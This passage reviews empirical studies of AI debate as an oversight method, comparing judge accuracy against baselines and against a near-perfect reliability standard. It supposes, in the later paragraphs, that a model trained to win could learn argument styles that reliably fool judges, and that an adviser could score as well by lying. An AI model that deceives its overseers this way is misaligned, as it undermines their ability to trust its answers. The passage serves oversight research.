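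So far, practice at winning has not favoured lies in this kind of debate. But the experimenters still assigned the sides, and most of the evidence comes from short stories, which leave little room for an obfuscated argument. The tests also assume that both debaters try to win, and two copies of one model might not. *Empirical Progress on Debate* notes that the studies show a supervisor reaching better verdicts, whereas the aim is to train a model that gives better answers. It is also unclear how a debate should reward a model when both answers are wrong.

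### A gain over a baseline or near-perfect reliability

OpenAI's team wanted judges to be right more than 90% of the time. Most later studies have asked whether debate beats some baseline. In 2025, commenting on the forum post by Brown-Cohen and Irving, Barnes argued for the older standard. She wanted experiments to test whether informed, well-trained judges who study each debate closely reach the correct answer "with very high reliability". Looking for a statistically significant gain requires many debates, so each one has to be cheap and shallow. Irving replied that her high standard had set her experiments apart from some later ones.

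*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) recorded what judges believed beforehand, to separate the effect of a debate from what they already knew. People's judgements improved after a debate, whereas a single adviser did not improve accuracy (51.3% before and 48.8% after). The improvement after debate shows that debate helps, but not that judges have become reliable.

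*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) tested how well people judge claims about COVID-19. Debate raised their accuracy by 6.9%, while a single adviser lowered it by 1.3%. Debate's advantage over the adviser was 15.2% for people with mainstream views about the disease and 4.7% for sceptics. After a debate, human judges judged about 70% of claims correctly. This is a success if measured by improvement, but it clearly fails Barnes's standard.

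The best results on hidden stories come closer. Khan and colleagues' human judges reached 88%, just under the 89% reached by people in an earlier study who had the text, so there may have been little left to gain. Michael and colleagues' 84% took months of work with experienced debaters. Bowman said the judge was confident and wrong in 6% or 7% of cases, and he saw no easy way to remove these errors.

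Some of them came from impatience. In a third of the mistakes in human debates, the judge stopped after one round or right after changing sides, which gave the debaters no chance to reply. The scoring rule gave judges little reason to hurry. A judge scored log₂ *p*, where *p* is the probability they gave the correct answer, minus 0.05 for each extra round. A well-calibrated judge who is 90% sure can expect a score of

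0.9 × log₂ 0.9 + 0.1 × log₂ 0.1 ≈ −0.47,

before any penalty. A further round that settled the matter would raise this to zero, a gain more than nine times its cost. Better training might therefore remove such mistakes, which supports Barnes's request for well-trained judges.

The lower standard is reasonable. Overseers have to use some method, and a better one is worth having even if it often fails. A reward that favours the truth in 84% of debates also gives a model an incentive to be truthful. Barnes herself told Filan in 2021 that any assurance from this kind of work would probably amount to "we can't do any better". But errors that persist in training are unlikely to be random. If one style of argument reliably fools judges, a model trained to win will use it more and more, and an average over a fixed set of debates won't show how bad this could get.

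A method can also produce accurate judgments without rewarding honesty. If an adviser is right 90% of the time and the judge always agrees with it, the judge is right 90% of the time too, but the adviser would score just as well by lying. *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms* (2025) therefore proposes comparing methods by how much better an agent scores when it tells the truth than when it deceives, rather than by the judge's accuracy.

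Debate can also make model judges less accurate. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* reports one analysis in which debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4% but lowered Claude Sonnet 4's from 85.3% to 79.0%, though the drop was just short of statistical significance. Anyone who plans to let a model judge most of the training debates would need to test that model first.

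High reliability may be more realistic if judges can decline to decide. Bowman's version of debate allows this, and he was content to leave many questions open as long as the confident verdicts were right. In Parrish and colleagues' two-round study, judges who had read all the arguments skipped 7% of the questions and got 78% of the rest right when they had only a weak incentive to abstain. With a stronger incentive, they skipped 22% and got 83% of the rest right. Abstaining helped, but the judges were still often wrong when they thought they knew the answer. Khan and colleagues found that people's confidence matched their accuracy more closely after a debate than after hearing one adviser, and that debate kept its lead in accuracy however many of the least confident verdicts the researchers discarded.
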